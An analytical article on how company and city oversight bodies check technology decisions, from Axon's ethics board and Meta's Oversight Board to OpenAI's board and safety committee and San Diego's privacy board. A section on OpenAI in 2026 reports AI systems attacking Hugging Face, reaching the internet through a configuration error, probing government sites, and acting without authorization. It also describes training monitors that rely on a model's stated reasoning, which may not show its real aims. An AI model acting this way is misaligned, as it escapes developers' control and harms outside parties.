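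Nobody can tell whether the vote against the pilot was a mistake. Axon estimated, without sharing its analysis, that police could have used an armed drone in place of lethal force in 57 percent of fatal police shootings. If the true figure is even a tenth of that, refusing to test the drone could lead to avoidable deaths. Board members who opposed the pilot worried about the drone's use in communities that police already watch heavily. In January 2023 the former members published a report that asked for accuracy and safety thresholds, approval by local lawmakers, and a human decision before any use of force. They warned that officers may use force more readily when they see a person only as a figure on a screen. Axon could meet most of their conditions, which suggests that as a group they were skeptics who did not reject the company's aims.

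After determined critics left the board, Axon replaced it in September 2022 with a less demanding body, an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council that reviews "a limited number of products per year." One of Axon's executive vice presidents leads it. A year later, The Markup found that the new council had published no reports or operating principles, and that the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website. Axon would not say whether the council was advising on armed drones.

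In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots for tactical teams. That September Axon said it had no armed drone for sale but was still exploring the idea. Its wider drone business has grown a great deal since. Axon (2026) announced in October that the Department of Homeland Security had chosen its system for monitoring airspace and identifying drones. In November it agreed to invest $1.2 billion in the drone maker Skydio and become the only distributor of Skydio's drones to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026).

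Police send these drones to emergencies ahead of officers. Axon says some agencies have cut their response times to priority calls by as much as 65 percent (Roebuck (2026), *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S*). Many people would welcome that, and a camera drone is far less alarming than an armed one in a classroom, but it still raises surveillance questions that the old board spent years considering.

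Axon's record may also suggest when advice works. Smith's 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, published three years before the board's vote, described a Taser drone stopping an attack on a daycare center. The board had persuaded Axon to give up facial recognition and the social media tool, but it could not talk the chief executive out of an idea he had promoted in print. A veto matters most for projects like this, where an adviser has little hope of changing the decision-maker's mind.

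### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (October 14, 2025) introduced a group of researchers and clinicians who study subjects such as teenagers' use of social media and digital treatments for mental illness. OpenAI set up the council while facing criticism over ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users. The members' role was to advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," the company wrote. It had already consulted some of them informally about parental controls, and they had influenced which controls it built first and how it worded warnings to parents.

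Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X, without warning his own staff, that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. In January 2026 the company briefed the council on this "adult mode," and the members opposed it unanimously, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways around the age checks. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach." The company had already told the council it intended to proceed.

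OpenAI chose these advisers, but none of them supported the plan. If the council had held a veto, OpenAI might have invited people more likely to agree with it.

In early March, OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's erotic mode, which it had planned to launch by the end of the month. It wanted to work on other products first, and it also cited internal concerns and technical problems. Later in March it shelved the mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on *Financial Times* reporting, describes several causes, each of which could have been enough to stop the launch.

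One was the age check, in which OpenAI's software guessed users' ages without asking for identity documents. At times it classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have let about 12 million minors into the erotic mode. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10 percent, which would still have let in about 10 million.

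Another difficulty was that OpenAI had built its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to reverse this safely. When they trained models on data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out.

Some employees doubted that the mode served OpenAI's mission, and one executive who opposed it was dismissed. Two people told the *Financial Times* that some investors could not see why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside." OpenAI was already facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The Next Web wrote that the investors' objection may have been decisive. The company also closed its video app Sora that week, so it may have been cutting back on consumer products for reasons that had little to do with the mode's merits.

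There is little evidence that the council stopped the launch. Its members objected in January, and OpenAI kept working on the mode for about two more months. Even without the council's advice, the age checks would have been a serious obstacle and investors would have known about the risk of lawsuits. But the council probably influenced what OpenAI wants to know before it tries again. OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to release the mode, and emotional dependency had been one of the council's main worries.

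A veto would have ended the project in January and saved some engineering work. It would have mattered much more if the age checks had worked and the investors had been keen, because the company would then have had few reasons to stop, and the risk of dependency among adults would have remained. But a veto would also have let a few psychologists decide whether adults should be free to take that risk. Psychologists can estimate how many adults would come to harm, but whether other adults should still be free to take the risk is a question of values. Altman had a point when he wrote that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world," and the council's members are not elected either.

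### Meta's Oversight Board

In a 2023 paper, Schuett and colleagues found only one ethics board whose decisions bind a company, Meta's Oversight Board. It reviews individual decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. If it rules that a post should go back up, Meta has to restore it. The board then had 22 part-time members, who served three-year terms that could be renewed twice and reportedly earned six-figure salaries.

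Meta pays the members indirectly. It funds a trust several years in advance, and the trust funds a separate company that has contracts with the members. Meta chose the trustees, but a committee of the board now selects new members, and anyone can suggest a candidate. The board's budget was about $20 million a year, roughly a hundred times the $180,000 or so that Axon's board of twelve would have cost in annual fees if every member had attended both meetings.

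*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two of the board's members, reports that the board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part. That figure is hard to interpret because a partial adoption may leave out the part that mattered, and a board that wants a good record can recommend what the company is likely to accept, like the official in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

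The board can make binding decisions on matters that have little effect on Meta's profits, such as whether to restore a post. It can only advise on policy questions that might affect profits more, such as whether to change the system that recommends posts to billions of people. Even a binding ruling rests on a contract. Schuett and colleagues point out that if a company refused to comply, the worst legal consequence would be liability for breaking that contract. In practice the bad publicity might matter more.

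An AI company could not simply copy this arrangement to review its releases. The Oversight Board chooses a few cases from an enormous number and rules on them after Meta has acted, so everything else carries on in the meantime. Meta can restore a post months later with limited harm. But a company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take them back, because other people will have copies. Any veto has to come before publication, so the release must wait for the reviewers. The arrangement would work better for decisions a company can reverse, such as banning a user or switching on a feature for a small group.

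### Testing the design advice

Yoshino and Lemos want each AI company to set up an independent body with funding the company cannot withdraw. Its members would serve fixed, staggered terms and could be removed only for misconduct or a similar cause. The body should publish its reasons, and the company should have to respond in public even to advice it is free to reject. Schuett and colleagues give similar advice on many of these points, but they are more cautious and conclude that most choices depend on the company. Yoshino and Lemos recommend a design much like that of their own board, but they also have more experience of such a body than almost anyone else.

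Secure funding would have changed little in any of the three cases. Google expected its council to serve without pay. Axon's members gave up their fees when they resigned, and there is no sign that money had kept them quiet before. OpenAI's advisers opposed the company unanimously, whatever it was paying them. Funding matters more to a body like Meta's, whose members may depend on a large salary and whose staff could not work without a budget. A separate trust would have let Google's council keep meeting after Google lost interest, but the council would have had nothing to review unless a contract required Google to send it the company's policies.

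Fixed terms and protection from removal guard against members being forced out. That did not happen at Axon, where the members left by choice, or, as far as anyone has reported, at OpenAI. These protections seem more relevant to Google, where staff wanted James removed for her opinions. But Google abolished the whole council instead, which a rule protecting individual members would not have prevented. The council would have needed a guarantee that it would exist for a set period. Even then, it would have started work among employees who resented it. James would have found it difficult to build good relationships with a few trusted employees, as Schuett and colleagues advise outside boards to do because information from management may be biased.

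The real problem at Google was the choice of members, and the advice on this is harder to follow. Schuett and colleagues recommend a formation committee with the time and expertise to pick the first members, and they warn that very controversial people can damage a board's credibility. But Google wanted members who would speak bluntly and disagree, and such people tend to be controversial. A company that avoids everyone its staff might object to will end up with a board that shares the staff's outlook. The company would do better to publish its criteria and a list of candidates before appointing anyone. Had Google done this, it would have learned of the objections to James while it could still respond by explaining the choice, adding members from the groups worried by her appointment, or choosing a different conservative.

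An external standard might also have helped. Yoshino and Lemos recommend one that the company cannot change for its own convenience, such as international human rights law. People who disagree about politics can still agree on whether a face recognition system breaks a specific rule. It would not have satisfied everyone, however. Gregory wanted Google to use human rights law too, and he concluded from it that anyone with a record of discrimination should not serve.

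Published reasons would have made the most difference at OpenAI, where outsiders learned from a newspaper that the council had opposed the erotic mode. If the members had published their objections in January and OpenAI had been obliged to answer, investors, employees and parents could have read both sides two months before the company changed course. OpenAI would have had to explain why it was going ahead with age checks that did not work. But the company would probably have told the council less. Advisers who publish everything may not get to see a product before it is finished, when their advice is most useful.

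Axon's board had published two annual reports and was working on a report about the drone when Smith made his announcement. It also had a written right to be consulted, which Axon ignored. The reports and the right to consultation did not prevent the plan, but they made the breach obvious, which gave the resignations much of their force. If an enforceable contract had penalized Axon for breaking its promise, Smith might have waited.

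If Axon's ethics board had held a veto, its 8–4 vote would have blocked the pilot under a simple majority rule. But eight out of twelve is 66.7 percent, just short of the 67 percent that Schuett and colleagues give as an example of a stricter rule. They also suggest that a company's directors could have the right to override an ethics board by the same majority the board reached. Axon's directors would then have needed two-thirds of their votes to go ahead, and shareholders could have asked each director to defend the decision.

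A veto over pilots would still not have prevented the June announcement, because Axon was only promising to develop the drones. The board would have needed power over development too, and would then have had to judge products with almost no evidence about them. A better rule might have let Axon do research freely but required the board's consent before it tested a weapon on the public or promised one to schools. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to oppose a board with binding powers. They leave open who would oversee such a board, but suggest that a central organization might supervise several companies' ethics boards.

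## OpenAI's board and its safety committee

Directors can restrain a company more than any ethics board can, because they can dismiss the person who runs it. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on November 17, 2023. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. OpenAI has since given a committee of directors the narrower power to halt a model's release. Whether the committee could enforce a halt in a serious dispute depends partly on why the board's dismissal of Altman was reversed.

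### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI started as a nonprofit research laboratory and later set up a commercial company to pay for the computers it needed. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Its directors owed their loyalty to the mission of building advanced AI that benefits humanity and did not answer to investors. Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 without getting a vote on the board. Tasha McCauley, who became a director in 2018, later described the organization as "structured to resist pressure from investors," according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

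David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, has explained that such directors oversee the managers but don't manage anything themselves. He counts choosing and evaluating the chief executive among their most important duties, and says they may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. The power to dismiss is in one respect stronger than a veto over projects, since the directors can remove a chief executive who ignores them. It is also much blunter, because using it over a single model would make the whole company's future uncertain.

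In 2023, many OpenAI employees held stakes in the company and were about to sell some of them in a deal that valued it at about $86 billion.

### The case against Altman

Much of the sworn evidence about the dismissal comes from the spring of 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and has a competing AI company, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the charitable mission, and he wanted the court to remove Altman. His lawyers had a strong reason to present Altman's critics as persuasively as possible, and two of those critics, McCauley and Helen Toner, had lost their board seats when Altman returned.

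*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the decision began when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and fellow director, confided his concerns. She said the directors saw "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of setting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying," which was reducing trust and productivity at the company.

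McCauley described repeated crises and a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. Her main complaint was that the nonprofit structure worked only if the managers kept the board informed, and she had "real doubts" that the directors could trust what Altman told them. The directors also complained that Altman had not told them about an early release of GPT-4 in India, which Microsoft had begun without the approval of the two companies' joint safety board.

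Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a similar charge about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, contending that Altman had released it without a safety review and falsely told others it did not need one. Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, had to assume that Molo would prove this. On that assumption, he said, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

### Altman's answer

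Altman disputed the testimony and told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He argued that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He also testified that the founders had not wanted any one person to control advanced AI, and that Musk had repeatedly sought that control.

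OpenAI lawyer Randall Jackson put the nonprofit's stake in the company at about $200 billion and asked Schizer whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that a more careful board would have had more money. The money still counts in OpenAI's favor, because a laboratory that had stayed small might have kept its principles while other companies built all the most powerful models. But a nonprofit can be rich and still badly informed, so Jackson's point does not answer McCauley's complaint.

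OpenAI can also cite the law firm WilmerHale, which its new directors hired to examine the dismissal. The firm concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about the safety of OpenAI's products. The testimony broadly fits this account, since Toner and Sutskever mostly complained about Altman's honesty. The directors were not trying to stop a particular project, but a board can't review projects properly if it can't trust what it is told about safety.

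The trial could not settle whether they were right about Altman, because the jury had to judge Musk's claims about the mission. Altman was still chief executive that September.

### Why the dismissal failed

The board said little more publicly than that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees had not seen Sutskever's memo. They knew that their chief executive was gone and that the sale of their shares was in doubt. McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup." Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's employees, and more than 700 of about 770 then signed a letter threatening to move there unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned.

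Loyalty, money and fear for the company all gave people a reason to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many of them thought the board was wrong about Altman. Sutskever also signed, and testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed, which is different from retracting what he had written in the memo. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief, also supported Altman's return, although Musk's lawyers later used her testimony to attack Altman's credibility. While he was out of the job, Altman texted her to ask if things were moving in a good or a bad direction. She answered, "Sam this is very bad," which suggests that neither of them took his return for granted.

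The threat of a mass departure was enough to make the directors give in, largely because they had a poor fallback, like the voters with a crumbling bridge in Romer and Rosenthal's example. They had first chosen between OpenAI under Altman and OpenAI under somebody else. After the letter, the likely alternative to Altman was an empty office, with Altman and the same researchers working at Microsoft, where no nonprofit would oversee them. Suppose the directors valued OpenAI under a new chief executive at 10, under Altman at 5 and the empty office at 0. They should have held out only if they thought the chance of a mass departure was below one half, which was hard to believe with more than 700 signatures on the letter.

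The directors kept their legal right throughout, but using it would have damaged the mission it was meant to protect. An overseer faces this problem whenever a project's staff and investors can take the work elsewhere.

The directors might have weakened the threat by giving employees reasons they could check, or by finding a successor senior staff had agreed to support. They might also have tried a milder step that few people would have resigned over, such as requiring the board's consent to each major release. But sounding out senior staff in advance could have revealed the plan to Altman, and a consent rule would have been of little use if he did not tell the board about releases.

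The directors' record on the tests for sabotage is mixed. Their stated reason for dismissing Altman fit their role, and much of their evidence came from one of the company's own leading scientists. But they did not announce what Altman had to do to keep his job, so employees could not judge whether he had failed to do it. This made the sabotage charge easier to believe. The charge still fits the facts poorly, at least for Sutskever, who stopped supporting the dismissal when he thought it would destroy the company.

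### The Safety and Security Committee

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried after Altman's return because the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. In May 2024 the board created a Safety and Security Committee made up of Altman and the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman, as chief executive, was helping to write recommendations about his own projects.

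Four months later, OpenAI made the committee independent and put Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, in charge (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). The other members were D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. Altman left the committee. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until its safety concerns were addressed. After two states wrote the committee into their agreements with OpenAI, the company could not lawfully ignore it the way it could set aside the objections of its well-being council.

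California and Delaware made those agreements with OpenAI in October 2025, when they allowed it to reorganize its commercial arm to raise money more easily. The company promised that financial considerations would come second in decisions about safety and security. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) describes Kolter's oversight as a key part of the deal. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board, not the company's, but he may attend all the company's board meetings and see the information that board gets about safety decisions. He said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Even so, they should make it harder for OpenAI to dissolve the committee the way Google dissolved its council.

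It is less clear how much power the committee has than the agreements suggest. O'Brien writes that the committee can halt a release it finds unsafe, but Kolter told him that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met." A request is weaker than an order, which would matter if Altman and the committee seriously disagreed.

The committee also enters the process late. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the committee oversees the result. Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests, though its members also have regular contact with the safety staff. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously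 optimistic" about Kolter, particularly if the committee could hire its own staff. Without its own staff, the committee has few ways to discover a problem that management has missed or played down.

### Who stopped what in 2026

Control over releases does not address dangers that arise while a company is training and testing a model. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI system attacked Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI restricted its research computers, and it stopped work four times over the next few months.

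| When | What OpenAI stopped | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| July | Training of its latest models, for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| From August 7 | Internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules | Astra's possible ability to carry out major cyberattacks |
| Late September to October 1 | Training of its most advanced models | A research model had reached the internet |
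| September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorized behavior |

A written rule caused the August stoppage. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could no longer rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its "Critical" threshold. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during the development of such a model, so nobody had to object before work stopped. A threshold like this can replace part of a skeptic's work without relying on a person who might burn out. But OpenAI wrote the rule and decides when the safeguards are good enough. It released GPT-6 Astra 27 days later, with stronger protections, and confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that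 the model had reached the Critical level.

OpenAI also gave some of its employees a duty to stop work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch models during training and tests, and alert the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Work is therefore supposed to stop when the teams are unsure, whereas a release goes ahead unless the committee steps in. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

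This arrangement will produce some false refusals, but half an hour of doubt about one training run does far less harm than a three-month wait for a committee. Its weak point is the alarm, because the monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research showing that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to reduce that risk.

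The September pause is harder to reconstruct. OpenAI announced it on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." In that condition, OpenAI named no one whose agreement it needed. In October, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gave a different trigger for the pause: a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

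The dates do not quite match either. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training restarted on October 1 after 11 days, which would mean it stopped around September 20, several days before the announcement. OpenAI did not announce the restart until October 23, so for about three weeks, any outside debate about whether it should resume training took place after it had already done so.

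On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar," according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. The Associated Press called this a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. The difference matters little because a successor is less than two months away.

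OpenAI had reasons to look cautious that week. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, and Brockman was due at a White House event on AI the next day. But Altman was also due to open OpenAI's annual developer conference that day, when a new flagship model would have been especially welcome. Holding the model back meant missing that opportunity, which makes the safety explanation more believable.

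On the public evidence, OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns and its management acted on them. Neither the company's two August announcements nor the Associated Press report on GPT-6.1 Astra mentions the Safety and Security Committee. The committee may have had nothing to decide, because management does not need permission to keep a model off the market. It could also have influenced the decision without voting. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch article, describes the committee as having the final say on releases such as Astra, so managers who expected a refusal might well have preferred to withdraw the model themselves.

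Before the restart, OpenAI tightened its security controls and barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The new controls limit what a model can reach during training but do not reduce its tendency to exceed its instructions, which was Jain's concern about GPT-6.1 Astra. They also do not apply when customers use the finished model.

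On the day it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. If OpenAI adopts this as a firm rule, whoever judges the documents will hold a veto over training as well as release, a further change that could matter more in the long run. The company treats full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as a goal to work toward.

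### Skeptics on the committee

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee, joined the committee in September 2026, six days after the release of GPT-6 Astra. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but he joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it. He also wants developers to share evidence about how well their safeguards work. He is a skeptic in the full sense, because he doubts that the work is safe and has named the kind of evidence that could reassure him.

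Christiano's statement also suggests why a skeptic might hesitate to use a veto. His estimates cover more than OpenAI, and he thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. If a rival is about to release a similar model, blocking OpenAI's would remove only part of the danger. The committee would then have only a poor fallback, as the board did in 2023. Christiano still thinks a single developer can do a lot alone, including slowing down when necessary.

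The other members' views are harder to judge. Kolter has followed OpenAI since its launch party in 2015, which could make him sympathetic to the company, but he also speaks of an "explosion of risks" and wants the committee to consider harm to users' mental health as well as weapons and cyberattacks. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman, the chief executive, in 2023 and stayed on the board afterwards. Nakasone and Seligman have experience in security and law, but that does not show how much evidence they will demand before approving a model. None of the members appears to reject OpenAI's aims. Unless the committee requires unanimity, Christiano cannot stop a release without persuading some of his colleagues.

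### Judging a secret veto

When O'Brien asked in November 2025 whether the committee had ever had to halt or change a release, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. His silence leaves open whether the committee approves everything, often demands changes, or deters managers from ever bringing it a model it would refuse. Ten months later, Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about what he thought of its approach to safety.

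There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of why a model is unsafe could help people misuse it. Privacy may also make members more willing to object, because management can present the delay as its own idea and nobody has to choose sides as the staff did in 2023. However, it also protects members who give in too easily.

A count of decisions would not help much here either. Eight approvals in a row would make the committee look lenient, since the independent skeptic in the earlier invented example would approve eight in a row only about 3 percent of the time. But management might have dropped the worst models before the committee reviewed them. Outsiders would learn more from a list of what the committee required before each approval. OpenAI could publish that list after the release, without details that would help an attacker. The attorneys general of California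 and Delaware could examine the rest in confidence, including any cases where the committee wanted a delay and did not get one.

Christiano wants the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." Results alone are an incomplete test of a veto. If a released model does serious damage, people will know that somebody was wrong to approve it, but if the committee wrongly blocks a model, people never see how it would have performed. A careless approval can also look wise if the model happens to do no harm.

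Openness might make the committee stronger as well as easier to judge. By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, about ten times the figure in the 2023 share deal, so employees and investors now have far more to lose from a stopped release. But employees' views seem to have changed too. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* reports that a petition called Pacing the Frontier gathered 394 signatures inside the company. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, addressed this letter to the committee, among others, because it is responsible for overseeing safety. In a dispute with management, the committee could have allies among the staff that the 2023 board lacked, provided that those employees knew what it had asked for and why.

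## City boards that review police cameras

OpenAI's committee works in private, but some American cities review police technology in public, so outsiders can see what happened to each objection. In San Diego and Oakland, a board of volunteers examines tools such as cameras that read license plates by computer vision, and the elected city council then decides whether the police may use them. The boards can only advise, but they can delay a project because the police must bring it to them before going to the council.

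Oakland created the first board of this kind in 2016, and San Diego copied it after mishandling its streetlight cameras. San Diego had agreed in 2016 to spend $30 million on streetlights with built-in cameras, which were supposed to collect data on traffic and parking. Police began using the footage to solve crimes in 2018 without telling the public, and after an outcry the city shut the cameras off in 2020. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, an immigrant group opposed to the cameras, tells this history. In 2022 the council passed a surveillance technology law, usually called the TRUST ordinance, and set up the Privacy Advisory Board.

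### The review procedure

San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024), the amended version of the law, requires a department that wants a new surveillance tool to write a report on the tool's likely effects and a policy for its use. The department must hold a public meeting in every council district where the tool will operate, then send the documents to the board. The board can recommend approval, recommend changes, object or take no position. If the board does nothing for 90 days, the department can go to the council without its advice. The council may approve the tool only if the benefits outweigh the costs, the policy protects civil rights, and no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less.

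At this stage the council has a veto, because the department cannot use a new tool without its approval. But once the council approves a policy, it stays in force until the council changes it. The board reviews each approved tool every year and can recommend that the city stop using it, but the tool keeps running unless a majority of the council votes to end its use. If the mayor vetoes that vote, the tool's opponents need six of the nine council members instead of five. As with Romer and Rosenthal's bridge, the outcome depends largely on what happens if the vote fails.

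### The first case

In early 2023 the San Diego police asked for cameras and plate readers on 500 streetlights. The city's Privacy Advisory Board first met on March 15, six months after the law took effect, and received the documents on April 11. The documents did not name the maker of the cameras or of the plate readers, according to the board's draft recommendation, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*. Seven weeks later the police identified the camera company, Ubicquia, but still did not name a supplier for the plate readers.

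The board wanted the names because some suppliers share plate data with immigration authorities, and because reported error rates for plate readers range from 10 to 30 percent. The police had also said that Ubicquia would use San Diego's data to train its computer vision model, which the board could not check for bias without knowing how it worked. The board sent the police 111 questions and asked several times to meet. The police answered some questions in writing but did not respond to the meeting requests.

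The case for the cameras had some merit. Police had used the earlier streetlights in 400 of more than 500,000 cases, and said that 100 crimes would have gone unsolved without them. The board replied that studies of plate readers had found no significant effect on crime rates. Both could be right, since cameras can help solve crimes without deterring them. Of the 331 public comments the board counted, 294 opposed the plan, although people who dislike a plan are more likely to comment.

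In June the board voted unanimously to recommend rejection. The council approved the cameras and plate readers on August 1. OB Rag's *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City?* (2025) reports a 6–3 vote on the readers.

The board's members behaved like skeptics. They accepted that the police were short of staff, listed what was missing from the documents and offered to help rewrite them. After losing the vote, they gave unanimous advice on the supplier's contract, warning that it did not forbid the supplier to share data. But the police had little reason to satisfy them, because on the city's reading of the law, the 90 days ran out on July 11 whether or not anyone had answered the questions. A veto would have forced the police to produce the missing information or give up the cameras. In Che and Kartik's model, a veto gives developers this extra incentive.

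### More than 300 technologies

The streetlights were among more than 300 technologies that the city counted as needing review. The original law gave the city one year to deal with those already in use. The board did not exist for the first half of that year, so it would have had to finish about 50 reviews a month in the second half.

In July 2023, before any technology had finished the process, the council voted unanimously to extend the grace period to September 2026 (KPBS's *San Diego City Council extends deadline for approval of city's surveillance technology* (2023)). The board's chair, Ike Anyanetu, said the city could meet the new deadline by reviewing seven or eight technologies a month, according to StateScoop. By January 2024 only the streetlight system had completed the process, which had taken eight months.

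The review process was paralyzed, but most police work continued. Departments could keep using the tools they already had during the grace period, so the backlog left hundreds of them in use without a review. City officials complained mainly that the slow process put new grants and contract renewals at risk.

The council voted 6 to 2 in January 2024 to amend the law. Among other changes, the amendment exempted security cameras in city buildings, emergency dispatch systems, a regional crime database, and software that police use to analyze data from approved tools. Mayor Todd Gloria's office had proposed cutting the board's time for each review from 90 days to 60. Board members called that unworkable, and the council kept the limit at 90 days.

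### Why it took so long

Gloria and most of the council blamed the law. Axios reported that the law covered key cards for entering city buildings, which affect employees, not the public. Even civil liberties groups agreed that the city could exempt some items. Few people attended some of the required public meetings.

The law also contradicted itself. Brian Hofer, who then chaired Oakland's commission and had advised San Diego, pointed out in *San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board Needs a Re-Set* (2023) that the police could not seek a contract until the board had reviewed the proposal. The board, however, had asked to see the contract first. Hofer agreed with the police that nobody could comply with the law as written, but noted that they had more than two years to suggest changes before it passed.

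Privacy advocates blamed the city. Government Technology's *San Diego Signs Sweeping Changes to Surveillance Law* reports their complaint that officials had never produced a definitive list of the city's technologies and had long left a board seat empty. Hofer partly agreed, because the police had refused to meet the board and had left out information the law required.

The dates in the streetlight case support the advocates. The board voted at most 80 days after it received the documents, so its own review accounts for no more than a third of the eight months. The missing information made the review of the cameras worse, but this one case cannot explain the whole backlog. The law was so broad that the original deadline was impossible to meet. Even with complete documents and helpful police officers, a volunteer board could not have carefully reviewed 300 technologies in a year.

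### Empty seats

After meeting in May 2024, the board did not meet again until September 19. KPBS's *San Diego's surveillance watchdog hobbled as mayor leaves vacancies unfilled* reports that the board lost three members between February and April. When a fourth, Khalid Alexander, resigned in June, it no longer had a quorum.

Anyanetu attributed the departures partly to ill health and partly to frustration with the city. Alexander wrote that most council members had "repeatedly chosen to dismiss the expert advice of this board." The departures sound like burnout, though the workload may have contributed to it as much as the lost votes did.

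The mayor appoints the board's members and the council confirms them. By July, Gloria had not sent the council any names that year. His office had received 12 applications over the previous year but had interviewed only three candidates in the last six months. His spokesperson said that the work was extensive and that each seat had strict requirements. One seat is for an accountant or auditor, and another is for a specialist in computer hardware or encryption. She did not say how many of the 12 applicants were unqualified.

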